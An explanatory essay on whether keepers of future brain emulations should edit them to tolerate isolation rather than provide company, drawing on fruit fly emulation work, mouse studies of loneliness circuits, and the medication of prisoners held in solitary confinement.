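# Editing emulated minds to tolerate isolation instead of providing contact

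## Emulated minds, minimum contact rules and the proposed edit

An emulated mind, or emulation, is a running software copy of a particular brain. Nobody has made one of a human or of any other mammal. If someone did, the copy would probably want company, because the original did. To keep it from suffering alone, its keeper (the person or organisation controlling the computer) would have to provide company or edit the emulation so that it minds being alone less. Company might mean a human visitor, a second emulation or a virtual world with others in it. Edits could differ greatly in what they change. One might stop the emulation from showing distress, another from feeling it, another from wanting company, and another from breaking down without it.

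Keepers would have practical reasons to prefer the edit. Company takes up a person's time or another emulation's share of the computer, whereas an edit that works on one emulation could be included in every later copy with almost no extra effort. The difference may be larger if emulations run fast. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, an article on the ethics of emulation, mentions that software brains could run a million times faster than human ones. That is a guess about future machines, but if it's right, an emulation would wait eleven and a half days each time a visitor paused for one second. Human visitors would be almost useless to it, so its keeper would have to slow it down or find it companions that run at the same speed.

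Hardly anyone has written about this exact choice, so most of what follows is inference from related work in the ethics of emulation, animal ethics, welfare science and the philosophy of well-being.

### How a brain would become software

The philosopher Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the main ethical questions in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). The publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), reproduces his account of the method, which is to scan a particular brain in detail, then build a software model of its physiology so faithful that the running model has "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain".

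*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes at length the steps involved in emulating an animal's brain. While the animal is alive, researchers record how its neurons fire. After its death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre through the stack of images, and people correct the tracing errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune them until the model's activity matches the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body. The body matters because a brain works on what its senses deliver. An emulation has only the senses its keeper has wired up, so it has no company or stimulation until someone decides to supply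 them.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulating a brain from simulating one. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

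The same contrast explains why an emulation would inherit social needs. If the diary is full of loneliness, the language model will write lonely sentences, but this is not evidence that anything in the model needs company. An emulation of the diarist would contain a working copy of whatever made the diarist lonely. The need for company would be copied with the rest of the brain, and leaving it out would take deliberate work.

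This assumes that copying the causal structure is enough to copy the mind, which some philosophers deny. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reports an objection from Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the material of neurons, for instance on the way they convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a copy made at the level of whole neurons might feel nothing. It could presumably still act lonely, and its thinking might still get worse in isolation, because those are effects of the causal structure. So if Mandelbaum is right, his objection affects whether isolation would be bad for the emulation, but a keeper who wanted useful work from it would still have to deal with its social machinery.

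### Emulations in late 2026

The most advanced whole-brain models so far are of fruit flies. On 7 March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems published a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell and eats. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The model has about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model goes back to a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. The new part was the connection to a body, which Eon had not released when The Decoder's article was written.

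*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) (roughly, "Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what Shiu's group measured from what it assumed in its model of the fly brain. The wiring and the number of contacts between any two cells come from the map, and the model uses that number as the strength of their connection. Another program predicted from the images which chemical each synapse releases. For everything else, the model uses one set of numbers for the entire brain. Each neuron accumulates current, leaks some of it, fires when it reaches a threshold and resets. The threshold is the same for all neurons because nobody can measure it cell by cell.

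That is enough for some purposes. When the modellers switch on the sugar-sensing cells, activity spreads through the network and within a few steps reaches MN9, the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. A real fly also extends its proboscis when it touches something sweet. Experimenters then took living flies and activated the cells identified using the model. Some of the predictions held up and others failed.

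Brain maps keep getting better. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections, and that programmers were using it within days. One of them, Alex Wormuth, had a model based on the map play the video game Doom, and sent a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells every time the character took damage, as a sort of punishment. That gives the model a crude way to learn from damage, but this is far from a need for company, and nothing in the demonstration shows that the model felt anything.

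It seems safe to conclude that no emulation running in late 2026 gets lonely, although this is an inference from how the models work, and nobody appears to have tested one for loneliness. Living flies court, fight and gather on food, so the wiring map may well include circuits that deal with other flies. But a need for company has to build up while the animal is alone and then change what it does. In Shiu's model, the only trace a cell keeps of its past is its electrical charge, which leaks away, and the connection strengths stay as the modellers set them, so an hour alone would leave the model much as it was. Neuromodulators, the slower chemical signals that shift a brain from one state to another for minutes or days, are the most likely carriers of such a need. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, write that brain models still largely omit them.

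Work on other species is less complete or concerns simpler animals. There are working models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and partial models of the larval zebrafish. For the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. A human piece of about the same size contains some 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Supercomputers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these were feasibility tests that used simplified neurons and didn't copy any particular person.

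The question of whether emulated minds need company will probably first become practical with mice, which are social mammals and the next target for emulation. Eon told reporters that it planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. That date looks optimistic, since Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that mapping the mouse brain alone would take about five years and $100 million, before any work to run the emulation. The essay's author, who spent a year on a 175-page report about the field, expects a human brain on a computer within the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

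### Sandberg's principle and virtual painkillers

Once a mouse emulation exists, there may be no way to find out whether it feels anything. To be safe, Sandberg recommends assuming that an emulation may have "the same mental properties as the original" and treating it as the original should be treated, according to a paper of his quoted in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*. Under this assumption, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. Evidence could overturn this assumption. Sandberg told Ars Technica that if the model's electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's, or looked like an epileptic seizure, one could conclude that the model probably wasn't conscious, though he found the seizure case more worrying.

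Michael Cook, MercatorNet's editor, argues that if the principle of caring about whatever can suffer leads to enforceable rights for software, something is wrong with the principle. He would apply the same reasoning to animal rights. But the argument can persuade only people who already find the conclusion absurd, and Cook gives little reason to think it absurd beyond its strangeness and his expectation that emulations will never exist.

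Most of Sandberg's examples concern pain, but the principle isn't limited to pain. If isolation harms a monkey, the keeper of an emulated monkey should assume that isolation harms the emulation too, and give it company.

However, Sandberg also suggested changing the emulation itself, which is the closest he comes to the proposed edit. He said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that treating emulated animals in ways that avoid pain "may mean giving them virtual painkillers or leaving out pain systems from the simulations". He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might work far better than real ones, because the programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. A keeper could switch a virtual painkiller on for an experiment and off afterwards, whereas an animal built without pain systems would never have had them.

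Sandberg's suggestion was about pain in animals, and was not approval in advance for editing out loneliness. Ars Technica remarks that the idea assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering, and lists a "blindingly monotonous environment" among his other worries. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk he gave in New York, gives a different remedy for each problem. The virtual mice get painkillers. If the virtual world turns out to be too boring, the answer is to build a better one, and nobody in the article suggests making its inhabitants less prone to boredom instead.

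Editing raises a further difficulty, which Sandberg doesn't seem to have addressed. Under his principle, a keeper should treat the copy as they would the original animal. But once the keeper has edited the copy, the original is no longer a reliable guide to it, at least in the respect that the edit changed. This may be manageable for pain, because Sandberg allows evidence such as missing pain signals to override the assumption. Someone could show the same for loneliness only if loneliness has signals of its own that a programmer could find and remove. Until someone does, the keeper should, on a cautious reading of the principle, continue to treat the edited emulation as a social animal.

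### Contact floors

A government or research funder could turn Sandberg's principle into a rule that sets the minimum company and stimulation a running emulation must get. Here, such a rule is called a *contact floor*. None seems to exist for emulations, but similar rules exist for prisoners and laboratory animals.

The United Nations' standard minimum rules for prisoners, known as the Nelson Mandela Rules since their revision in 2015, define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and forbid it for more than 15 days in a row. They aren't binding like a treaty, but courts and inspectors cite them. For laboratory primates, social housing is the default, with exceptions. European Union law requires laboratories to house social species in stable, compatible groups and to keep any permitted period of single housing as short as possible. The American guide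 to the care of laboratory animals also treats single housing of a social species as an exception that needs justification.

A minimum contact rule could copy either form, but it would also have to specify whether time is measured as the emulation experiences it or as people outside do, which neither form does. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience 15 days of solitary confinement in about 22 minutes of outside time. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether a human emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can interact with people outside.

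How such a rule would apply to an edited emulation depends largely on whether it sets an input standard or an outcome standard. An input standard specifies what a keeper must provide, such as a number of hours of company a day. An inspector can check this from the visiting log without knowing how the emulation feels. An outcome standard specifies the state the protected being must be in, such as free of distress. The keeper chooses the method, and might try either company or an edit, so an inspector needs some way to tell what state the emulation is in.

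## What a need for company consists of and which parts could be edited

A lonely person shows distress, feels bad, wants company and may, after long enough, stop thinking clearly. These usually occur together, but an edit could remove one and leave the others, so an inspector checking whether an emulation was all right on its own would first have to decide which of them to look for.

Suppose a keeper runs an emulated adult alone for thirty subjective days, twice as long as the Mandela Rules allow a prisoner to be held in solitary confinement. The emulation has a comfortable virtual flat, books and some work. It gets no visitors or messages and doesn't know when the isolation will end.

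The example includes the flat and the books to rule out boredom. In *Brief for Amici Curiae*, filed in support of a prisoner's lawsuit, Kupers, Haney and colleagues (2023) name two basic needs that solitary confinement can leave unmet: social contact and positive stimulation from one's surroundings. An edit that dealt only with loneliness would still leave an emulation in an empty grey room without enough stimulation.

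The keeper could make four kinds of edit. A display edit stops the emulation from showing or reporting distress. A feeling edit stops isolation from feeling bad. A desire edit removes the wish for company, and a dependence edit stops isolation from damaging thought, memory or mental stability. If each did exactly that and nothing else, the thirty days would go roughly like this:

| | Shows distress | Feels lonely | Wants company | Mind deteriorates |
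| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | yes | yes | yes, at least at first | probably |
| Display edit | no | yes | yes, at least at first | probably |
| Feeling edit | less | no | yes | unknown |
| Desire edit | less | perhaps | no | unknown |
| Dependence edit | yes | yes | yes | no |

The uncertain entries depend on how these parts of the need are connected in the brain, and most knowledge of those connections comes from mice.

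### Hiding the distress

A display edit would be the easiest to make because the keeper wouldn't have to understand loneliness. A filter between the emulation and the outside world could relax its virtual face, steady its voice and delete complaints from its messages. The emulation would be just as lonely during thirty days of isolation, but it couldn't tell anyone. General sedation would also quieten it, but would dull everything else too.

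An experiment on mice shows that one sign of trouble can disappear while another stays. Zelikowsky, Hui and colleagues (2018), in *The neuropeptide Tac2 controls a distributed brain state*, kept mice alone for two weeks and compared them with mice housed in groups, eight of each. The isolated mice were much more aggressive towards a submissive intruder. They also stayed frozen after a threat, such as a dark disc expanding overhead, had gone. Isolation raised the activity of a gene called *Tac2*, which codes for a signalling molecule, three- to eightfold in several brain regions.

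The team then put osanetant, a drug that blocks the molecule's receptor, into one region at a time, using six or seven mice per group. In one part of the hypothalamus, it ended the aggression but not the prolonged freezing, so mice tested only for aggression would have seemed cured. In another region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, it ended the prolonged freezing, but the mice still attacked.

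Hormone tests might not help. *Stress Varies Along the Social Density Continuum*, a review of research on crowding and isolation, reports that isolation strongly affects the behaviour of adult rodents but does not appear to raise corticosterone, their main stress hormone. The review adds that the effect seems to differ between the sexes.

### Feeling lonely and wanting company

In people, loneliness and the desire for contact tend to rise together. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* reports that volunteers rated the two separately during a period alone, and both ratings rose with each hour. This could be because loneliness causes the desire or because something else causes both.

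Tomova and her colleagues at MIT (2020) looked for the wish for company in the brain. They kept 40 healthy adults alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier, and on average the group was less happy and craved company more. Each person then viewed pictures of favourite foods, favourite social activities and flowers in a brain scanner. The team expected a dopamine-rich part of the midbrain, which responds to food pictures in hungry people, to respond to social pictures in isolated people.

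The evidence for this was mixed. Social pictures produced no significantly greater response after isolation than after fasting across the whole anatomically defined region. The expected difference did appear in the part of the midbrain that a separate task had shown to be most sensitive to reward and novelty, but even there the response wasn't significantly higher than on an ordinary day. People with stronger midbrain responses had reported more craving on a questionnaire before the scan, but not when the researchers asked them during it. So isolation seems to make people crave company much as fasting makes them crave food, but the scans don't identify anything precise enough to edit.

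Researchers can be more precise with mice because they can switch chosen neurons on and off with light. But as Tomova points out, nobody can tell whether an isolated mouse feels lonely, so researchers usually watch where it goes instead. If a mouse avoids a place where the light comes on, they infer that the light makes it feel bad. If it spends more time near another mouse, they infer that it wants company.

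By these measures, Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, found neurons that contribute to both. Inputs to these brainstem neurons became stronger after a mouse had spent 24 hours alone, but not after a whole group was moved to a new cage. When the team used light to switch the neurons on in group-housed mice, the mice spent more time near another mouse, but with no other mouse present they avoided the place where the light came on. Switching the neurons off did not change how sociable group-housed mice were, but in mice that had spent a day alone it prevented the usual increase in interest in company. This is encouraging for a desire edit because it suggests that a keeper might remove the craving that isolation produces without reducing ordinary friendliness.

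*Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* (Lee, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that activating the neurons' branch to one part of the amygdala made mice avoid a place, while activating the branch to another part made them more sociable and caused no avoidance. Fewer than a tenth of the neurons with a branch to the second part also had one to the first. If people are similar, the unpleasant feeling of isolation and the desire for company could be edited separately. The avoidance result is fairly weak, however, because it comes from 14 mice and 8 controls and only just reached statistical significance.

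*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) also supports this. The team separated adult sister mice for up to five days, then timed their contact once they were reunited. The longer the separation, the more contact the mice sought, and one hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. In the hypothalamus, the team found one set of neurons that was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when company arrived. A second set did the opposite and helped shut off the first.

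Switching on the isolation neurons in mice that had just been living in company made them seek more company and avoid the place where the neurons were switched on. Switching the same neurons off in isolated mice, seven or eight per test, reduced their interest in company. The team then activated only the fibres that run from these neurons to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant states. The six mice in this test avoided the place where the fibres were activated but became no more sociable.

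A feeling edit might therefore weaken the connection to the habenula, and a desire edit might make the isolation neurons less active. But the habenula and amygdala experiments switched connections on, so they don't show that cutting those connections would stop isolation from feeling bad. Other routes could have the same effect. The craving may also have other sources. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* implicates the insular cortex in mice, and *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving* implicates the hormone oxytocin acting in the midbrain.

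After a successful feeling edit, the emulation would still want company during the thirty days. It might ask for a visitor every morning and take the refusal calmly. Or the refusals might frustrate it, in which case the keeper would have replaced one bad feeling with another. After a desire edit, it would stop asking but might not feel any better, just as people with depression often lose interest in their friends without becoming happier alone. None of these experiments can show whether losing the wish for company would in itself leave the emulation worse off.

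### Whether relieving the feeling prevents the damage

If loneliness itself does the damage, a good enough edit to that feeling would also protect the emulation's mind. If the damage comes from the lack of social activity, for instance because unused circuits deteriorate, the emulation could feel fine for thirty days and still end up with a damaged mind.

Research on myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals along nerve fibres, gives some support to the second possibility. *Impaired adult myelination in the prefrontal cortex of socially isolated mice* (2012) reports that long isolation impaired myelin in the front of the brain. According to Medical Xpress (2012), after eight weeks alone the mice showed no interest in an unfamiliar mouse, which is unusual for such a social animal. Returning them to company restored their behaviour. Shorter isolation also affected myelin but didn't change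 behaviour. Perhaps it didn't upset the mice much, or perhaps it did and the tests didn't detect it.

Myelin loss may be a cause of the withdrawal, not just a side effect. In *Region-specific myelin differences define behavioral consequences of chronic social defeat stress*, researchers removed myelin from the same part of the brain, and the mice avoided company until it grew back. But myelin loss can't fully explain how isolated mice behave. *Analysis of the influences of social isolation on cognition* found similar losses in that region in mice isolated at different ages and for different lengths of time, although their behaviour differed.

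A drug can also undo the withdrawal. In *Clemastine Enhances Myelination in the Prefrontal Cortex and Rescues Behavioral Changes*, Liu, Dupree and colleagues (2016) gave isolated mice two weeks of clemastine, an old allergy medicine that promotes the growth of myelin. *Myelin, white matter, and social deficits in autism spectrum disorder*, a review, describes the treated mice as having thicker myelin and being more sociable. This is some of the best evidence that a dependence edit is possible, since the drug did some of what company had done in the earlier experiment. But it also restored the mice's interest in company, and a dependence edit might likewise preserve a wish for company that isolation would otherwise have worn down. The emulation would then still think clearly on day thirty but be as lonely as ever.

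Zelikowsky and colleagues gave mice osanetant every day of their two weeks alone, then tested them a day after the last dose. The treated mice showed neither the extra aggression nor the prolonged freezing. The team also says, without giving the data, that treated mice could go back to their old cagemates without a fight, whereas untreated mice attacked theirs. But the tests measured aggression and reactions to threats, not loneliness. The drug may have prevented the changes in mice that were still lonely, so the results don't show that relieving distress prevents harm.

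The need for company and the damage from isolation also seem to be at least partly separate processes because they develop at different times, although early distress could still set off the later damage. In the hypothalamus study, the need began to build within hours and stopped growing after five days. Zelikowsky's team found none of its reported changes after 24 hours, and the review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* says the effects of chronic isolation begin at about two weeks and then get worse. The experiment closest in length to the thirty-day example, summarised in the review *Friend of the Devil*, isolated adult male mice for 28 days. The mice became more anxious and showed signs like those of depression, and several genes involved in learning were less active in two brain regions. A month is a much larger part of a mouse's life than of a person's, so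 this doesn't show what day 28 would be like for a human emulation.

Researchers could come close to settling whether a feeling edit also stops the damage from isolation by silencing the isolation neurons of mice that live alone for several weeks, then testing their memory and examining their myelin. Nobody appears to have done this experiment. Until someone does, a keeper who installs such an edit should assume that the damage continues.

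The gradual loss of interest in company also creates a problem for inspectors. Tomova found that people who were lonelier before the experiment craved contact less after their day alone. If an emulation has stopped asking for visitors by day thirty, a desire edit could be working, or isolation could have harmed the emulation.

### What an alarm is for

Ding Liu and colleagues suggest that the unpleasantness of isolation is an alarm signal that evolved to send animals back to their group. Pain is also an alarm, and a few people live without it from birth. In 2006 the geneticist James Cox and colleagues described six children from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain, because a mutation had disabled a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them, and some had broken bones without noticing. The boy who first drew the researchers'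 attention to the families used to put knives through his arms as a street performance, and he died before he was fourteen after jumping off a roof.

Pain protects children by changing what they do, and loneliness normally protects people the same way, by making them look for company. The emulation in the flat has nobody to find. A defender of the feeling edit could fairly say that loneliness only torments someone who can't act on it, so the emulation loses much less by having it removed than those children lost by not feeling pain.

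The keeper, however, can act on the emulation's loneliness. A complaint on day ten may be the only thing that prompts anyone to check the emulation's memory or cut the isolation short. Parents of children who can't feel pain learn to inspect them for cuts and burns, and a keeper who had suppressed loneliness would likewise have to test the emulation regularly for damage. The edit would also have to be reversible, because if it stayed in place after day thirty, the emulation might have little to prompt it to go back to other people.

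### From a mouse circuit to an emulated person

A keeper who wanted to turn down the isolation neurons in a human emulation would first have to find them. The hypothalamus team identified such neurons in mice by the genes they use and by marking the cells that were active when a mouse was alone. A connectome doesn't record which genes each cell uses, but the keeper could run the emulation alone and then in company, and compare the activity of every neuron. That would be far easier in software than in a living brain, if the emulation is accurate enough, but it would involve making the emulation lonely.

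Osanetant could act on an emulation only if the modellers had included the receptor it blocks and the other machinery of slow chemical signalling. Zelikowsky said in a statement from Caltech that humans have a similar *Tac2* system, so a faithful human emulation should have one too. But the receptor has other functions in humans. Women already take fezolinetant, which blocks it, for hot flushes during the menopause.

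All six mouse strains in the hypothalamus study sought more contact after isolation, but some did so much more than others. In the most sensitive strain, touch mattered most. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider were as eager for contact afterwards as mice kept alone. Running thirty times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced their need for contact, and soft touch reduced the activity of more than 90 per cent of their isolation neurons. Another common laboratory strain showed no preference for the cloth.

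Soft cloth probably wouldn't do as much for a person. Tomova notes that people can be alone without feeling lonely and can feel lonely in a crowd. Her volunteers also knew when their ten hours would end, while the emulation doesn't know when its thirty days will. It may also remember a husband or a sister, and know that the person it was copied from still sees them. Quietening a signal in the hypothalamus might remove a general urge for contact but leave the emulation missing those particular people as much as before.

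### Side effects on attachment, empathy and learning

Later research found that the channel missing in the children who couldn't feel pain is also needed for smell. Edits to social need would probably have unexpected effects too, because the cells and chemicals involved have several functions.

The most obvious risk of a desire edit is that it could damage attachment. When Ding Liu and colleagues blocked oxytocin receptors in isolated mice, the mice sought less contact on reunion, which makes oxytocin a possible target for the edit. But prairie voles need both oxytocin and dopamine to bond with a mate, according to the review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*. An emulation with that edit might get through its thirty days easily and then be unable to grow close to anyone, or no longer care much about the people it remembered.

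The evidence on empathy is less direct. The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues showed videos of painful accidents to people with congenital insensitivity to pain. When they could not see or hear the victim's reaction, these people judged the accidents less painful than other viewers did, although they could recognise pain in a face. By analogy, an emulation that had never felt lonely might recognise loneliness in someone crying but overlook it in someone hiding it. An edit made in adulthood might do less harm, because the emulation would remember what loneliness was like. The problem would be more serious if the emulation's job was to look after other emulations.

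Such edits could also impair learning and caution. Lee and colleagues list other functions of the brainstem neurons that respond to isolation, including memory for rewards, pain relief, fear and wakefulness. The drug osanetant, delivered to one part of the amygdala, made mice freeze less while a threat was still present, even though this reaction was normal and isolation hadn't altered it. According to a summary on Neuroscience News' *Tac2* page, the drug had opposite effects on male and female mice's recall of traumatic events, so an edit that worked on one emulation could affect another quite differently.

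A dependence edit meant only to prevent damage could also make an emulation less adaptable. In software, a keeper could stop an emulation from losing myelin by holding its myelin constant. However, *Impaired adult myelination in the prefrontal cortex of socially isolated mice* suggests that changes in myelin are one way an adult brain adapts to experience. If so, fixed myelin would protect the emulation from some effects of isolation, but the emulation might also learn less from the books in its flat and adjust less well to company when it finally had some.

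## Drugs given to isolated prisoners and singly housed monkeys

Nobody can yet edit a brain to remove loneliness, but doctors already medicate prisoners in solitary confinement, and vets medicate monkeys caged alone. The results give some idea of how far changing the brain can make up for a lack of company. They also suggest what people in charge of captives might do with a fairly cheap way to calm them.

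### Medication in American prisons

In *Silent Cells* (2019), the sociologist Anthony Ryan Hatch argues that American institutions use psychotropic drugs, such as antidepressants, antipsychotics and sedatives, to manage the people they hold. Prisons are his main example, and others include nursing homes, foster care and immigration detention. He accepts that doctors prescribe some of these drugs to treat psychiatric symptoms. Ford's *Book Review* of *Silent Cells* (2020) quotes a passage in which Hatch says that other prescriptions have more to do with "the need to maintain order".

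Hatch's best-known figures come from a federal census of state prisons in 2000. It found that 73 per cent of them distributed psychotropic drugs, and that the share rose with the level of security:

| Security level | State prisons distributing psychotropic drugs, 2000 |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum or high | 95% |
| Medium | 88% |
| Minimum or low | 62% |

These are percentages of prisons, though they are easily misread as percentages of prisoners. A prison presumably counted whether it medicated five people or five hundred. Ridgeway (2024), a Canadian prisoner's review of the book *Silent Cells*, says that over 73 per cent of maximum-security prisoners take such drugs. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which published the census results, put the share of all state prisoners taking them at about one in ten. The rise with security level is also weak evidence of drugging for control, because stricter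 prisons may hold more people with serious mental illness.

The figures also don't show how many isolated prisoners are sedated, or whether any are. Ford considers this the book's one weakness, because it leaves unclear how much prisons are carelessly treating a real mental health crisis and how much they are using drugs as "chemical straitjackets". Hatch sees the missing numbers as part of the problem. According to Ridgeway, the "silent cells" of the title are both the quietened brains of captives and the gaps in public knowledge about what the drugs do to them. Hatch may be right that institutions prefer not to count, but that preference isn't evidence of how many isolated prisoners are sedated.

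*Solitary Confinement and Mental Illness in U.S. Prisons* (Metzner and Fellner, 2010) describes the usual mental health care in isolation units as medication, a clinician who stops at the cell door to ask how the prisoner is, and an occasional private meeting. Group therapy and organised activities are usually unavailable, partly because of staff shortages and rules that keep prisoners in their cells. Medication is one of the few treatments prisoners can receive without leaving their cells. Metzner and Fellner also say that many prisoners with mental illness will not get better while they remain isolated, and that some improved when lawsuits forced prisons to give them therapy and more time outside their cells.

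### The clozapine study

Few studies have measured how psychiatric drugs affect prisoners in isolation. For *Effect of Clozapine on Time Assigned to Restrictive Housing*, Zarzar, Mayo and colleagues (2021) searched the medical literature and found no earlier study of whether any psychotropic drug changed how long prisoners were assigned to disciplinary isolation. They tested clozapine, an antipsychotic that doctors use for schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. It also seems to reduce aggression and self-injury, including in people who aren't psychotic.

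The team reviewed the records of all 84 prisoners who started clozapine in North Carolina's prisons over three and a half years, and analysed the 59 who took it for at least three months in a row. Of these, 36 had a personality disorder without a psychotic illness and 23 had a psychotic illness. The team counted the days of isolation each prisoner received as punishment during up to a year of treatment and during an equally long period before the first dose.

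The total fell from 13,500 days to 3,560, and recorded assaults on staff fell from 27 to 7. The change was uneven, however. In the first three months of treatment, 23 prisoners had fewer days of isolation than in the three months before, six had more, and 29 had none in either period.

There was no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Doctors probably start clozapine when a patient is doing especially badly, and people at their worst often improve anyway. Most of the prisoners began treatment on an inpatient unit, where staff offered them group therapy and may have paid them more attention. The analysis also left out the 25 people who didn't complete three months, some of whom may have stopped because the drug didn't suit them. The team points out that the benefit persisted among those treated for a year, which makes a placebo effect less likely. That doesn't rule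 out the other explanations, but it would be surprising if clozapine had contributed nothing to a fall of nearly three quarters.

Prisoners on clozapine broke fewer rules, so prisons sentenced them to less isolation. Even if the drug caused the whole fall, a keeper would want an edit to do something different, which is to make isolation tolerable. Nobody asked the prisoners whether their remaining days in isolation were easier to bear, and the records contained no standard measure of sedation. The study is evidence that a drug can help keep someone out of solitary confinement, but nobody seems to have tested in prisoners whether one could help someone stay there unharmed.

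### Treating an illness or making a cell bearable

Zarzar's patients all had diagnosed disorders. A drug given to a healthy prisoner so that he minds isolation less would not treat a disorder. Crutchfield and Redinger (2022) distinguish treatment from chemical restraint in *The Conditions for Ethical Chemical Restraints*. They imagine a man with schizophrenia who believes that hospital staff are poisoning his food and tries to hit them with his tray. His psychiatrist orders an injection of haloperidol, lorazepam and diphenhydramine. The haloperidol counts as treatment because it reduces delusions. The other two are chemical restraints because they are given to sedate him and do nothing for schizophrenia. A single drug can also be both. Olanzapine works against delusions at 5 to 10 milligrams, but if the psychiatrist gives 20 and the man can't stay awake for the next eight hours, it has restrained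 him as well.

By this standard, a prisoner who had schizophrenia before he was isolated and stays on his usual antipsychotic is being treated, while a healthy prisoner sedated because he shouts all night is being restrained. It's harder to classify a prisoner who was well before isolation and became depressed or psychotic in his cell, as Metzner and Fellner say can happen. An antidepressant would be treatment for him, but the prison would be treating an illness it was also causing. Metzner and Fellner quote a federal judge who compared isolating mentally ill prisoners to putting someone with asthma "in a place with little air". An inhaler would be the right treatment for that person, but they should also be let out.

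Metzner and Fellner similarly conclude that prison doctors may treat isolated patients but must also press the prison to change its policy and, if that fails, campaign in public. Presumably an engineer who edited an isolated emulation would have the same duty to press for change, at least where the isolation was avoidable.

Some of the edits differ in the same way. An emulation that gets lonely after a week alone isn't ill, because a healthy person would feel the same, so a feeling edit would be more like the sedative than the antipsychotic. A dependence edit, which would protect memory and mental stability, is closer to preventive medicine.

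### What the law allows

*Washington v. Harper* (1990) is the leading American case on medicating prisoners against their will. According to *Forced Medication of Prison Inmates* (Black, 2008), Walter Harper went to prison for robbery in 1976, assaulted two nurses while on parole and returned to prison in 1981. A year later he refused to keep taking antipsychotics. Prison policy allowed staff to medicate him anyway if he had a mental disorder and was gravely disabled or likely to do serious harm. He was first entitled to a hearing before a psychologist, the prison's associate superintendent and a psychiatrist who wasn't treating him.

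Harper argued that only a court should make such a decision. Washington's highest court agreed, but the US Supreme Court reversed its ruling. A prison rule that limits a constitutional right need only be "reasonably related to legitimate penological interests", and the Supreme Court thought medical professionals might protect a prisoner's interests better than a judge. The dissent pointed out that the prison appointed even the adviser who helped the prisoner at the hearing.

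The ruling gives prisons a lot of freedom, but it covers only prisoners who have a serious mental illness and are dangerous, and the treatment must be in their medical interest. A prison could hardly use it to justify drugging a healthy prisoner who found his cell unbearable.

Federal prisons have a more explicit rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Services* section, as it stood in July 2026, allows psychiatric medication only for "diagnosable mental illnesses and disorders, and their symptoms". *Psychiatric Evaluation and Treatment* (2011), the Federal Bureau of Prisons' policy for applying the regulation, adds that staff must not use such medication as "a method of chemical control for behaviors unrelated to mental illness". The bureau could presumably change this instruction more easily than the regulation. State prisons, which hold most American prisoners, have their own rules.

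The policy's definition of psychiatric medication also leaves out sleeping pills and minor tranquillisers, so its ban on chemical control doesn't clearly cover them. Someone might well choose a minor tranquilliser such as diazepam (Valium) to get a healthy person through a month alone. Other rules on prescribing would still apply.

In an emergency, federal staff can medicate a mentally ill prisoner without a hearing, but only if alternatives "(e.g., seclusion or physical restraint)" are unavailable, unsuitable or wouldn't work. Staff must therefore consider isolation before drugs, and the regulation doesn't seem to have been written with drugs meant to prolong isolation in mind. If a government copied it for emulations, a keeper couldn't edit away ordinary loneliness unless someone first called it a disorder.

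### Conditions for ethical chemical restraint

Crutchfield and Redinger set four conditions for giving a patient a drug that calms them but leaves them conscious. The drug must restrict the patient's liberty less than any other way of achieving the aim. It must be medically appropriate, meaning that its benefits justify its burdens. The patient must give informed consent unless a standard exception applies, such as an emergency. The main purpose must be to leave the patient better able to make their own decisions.

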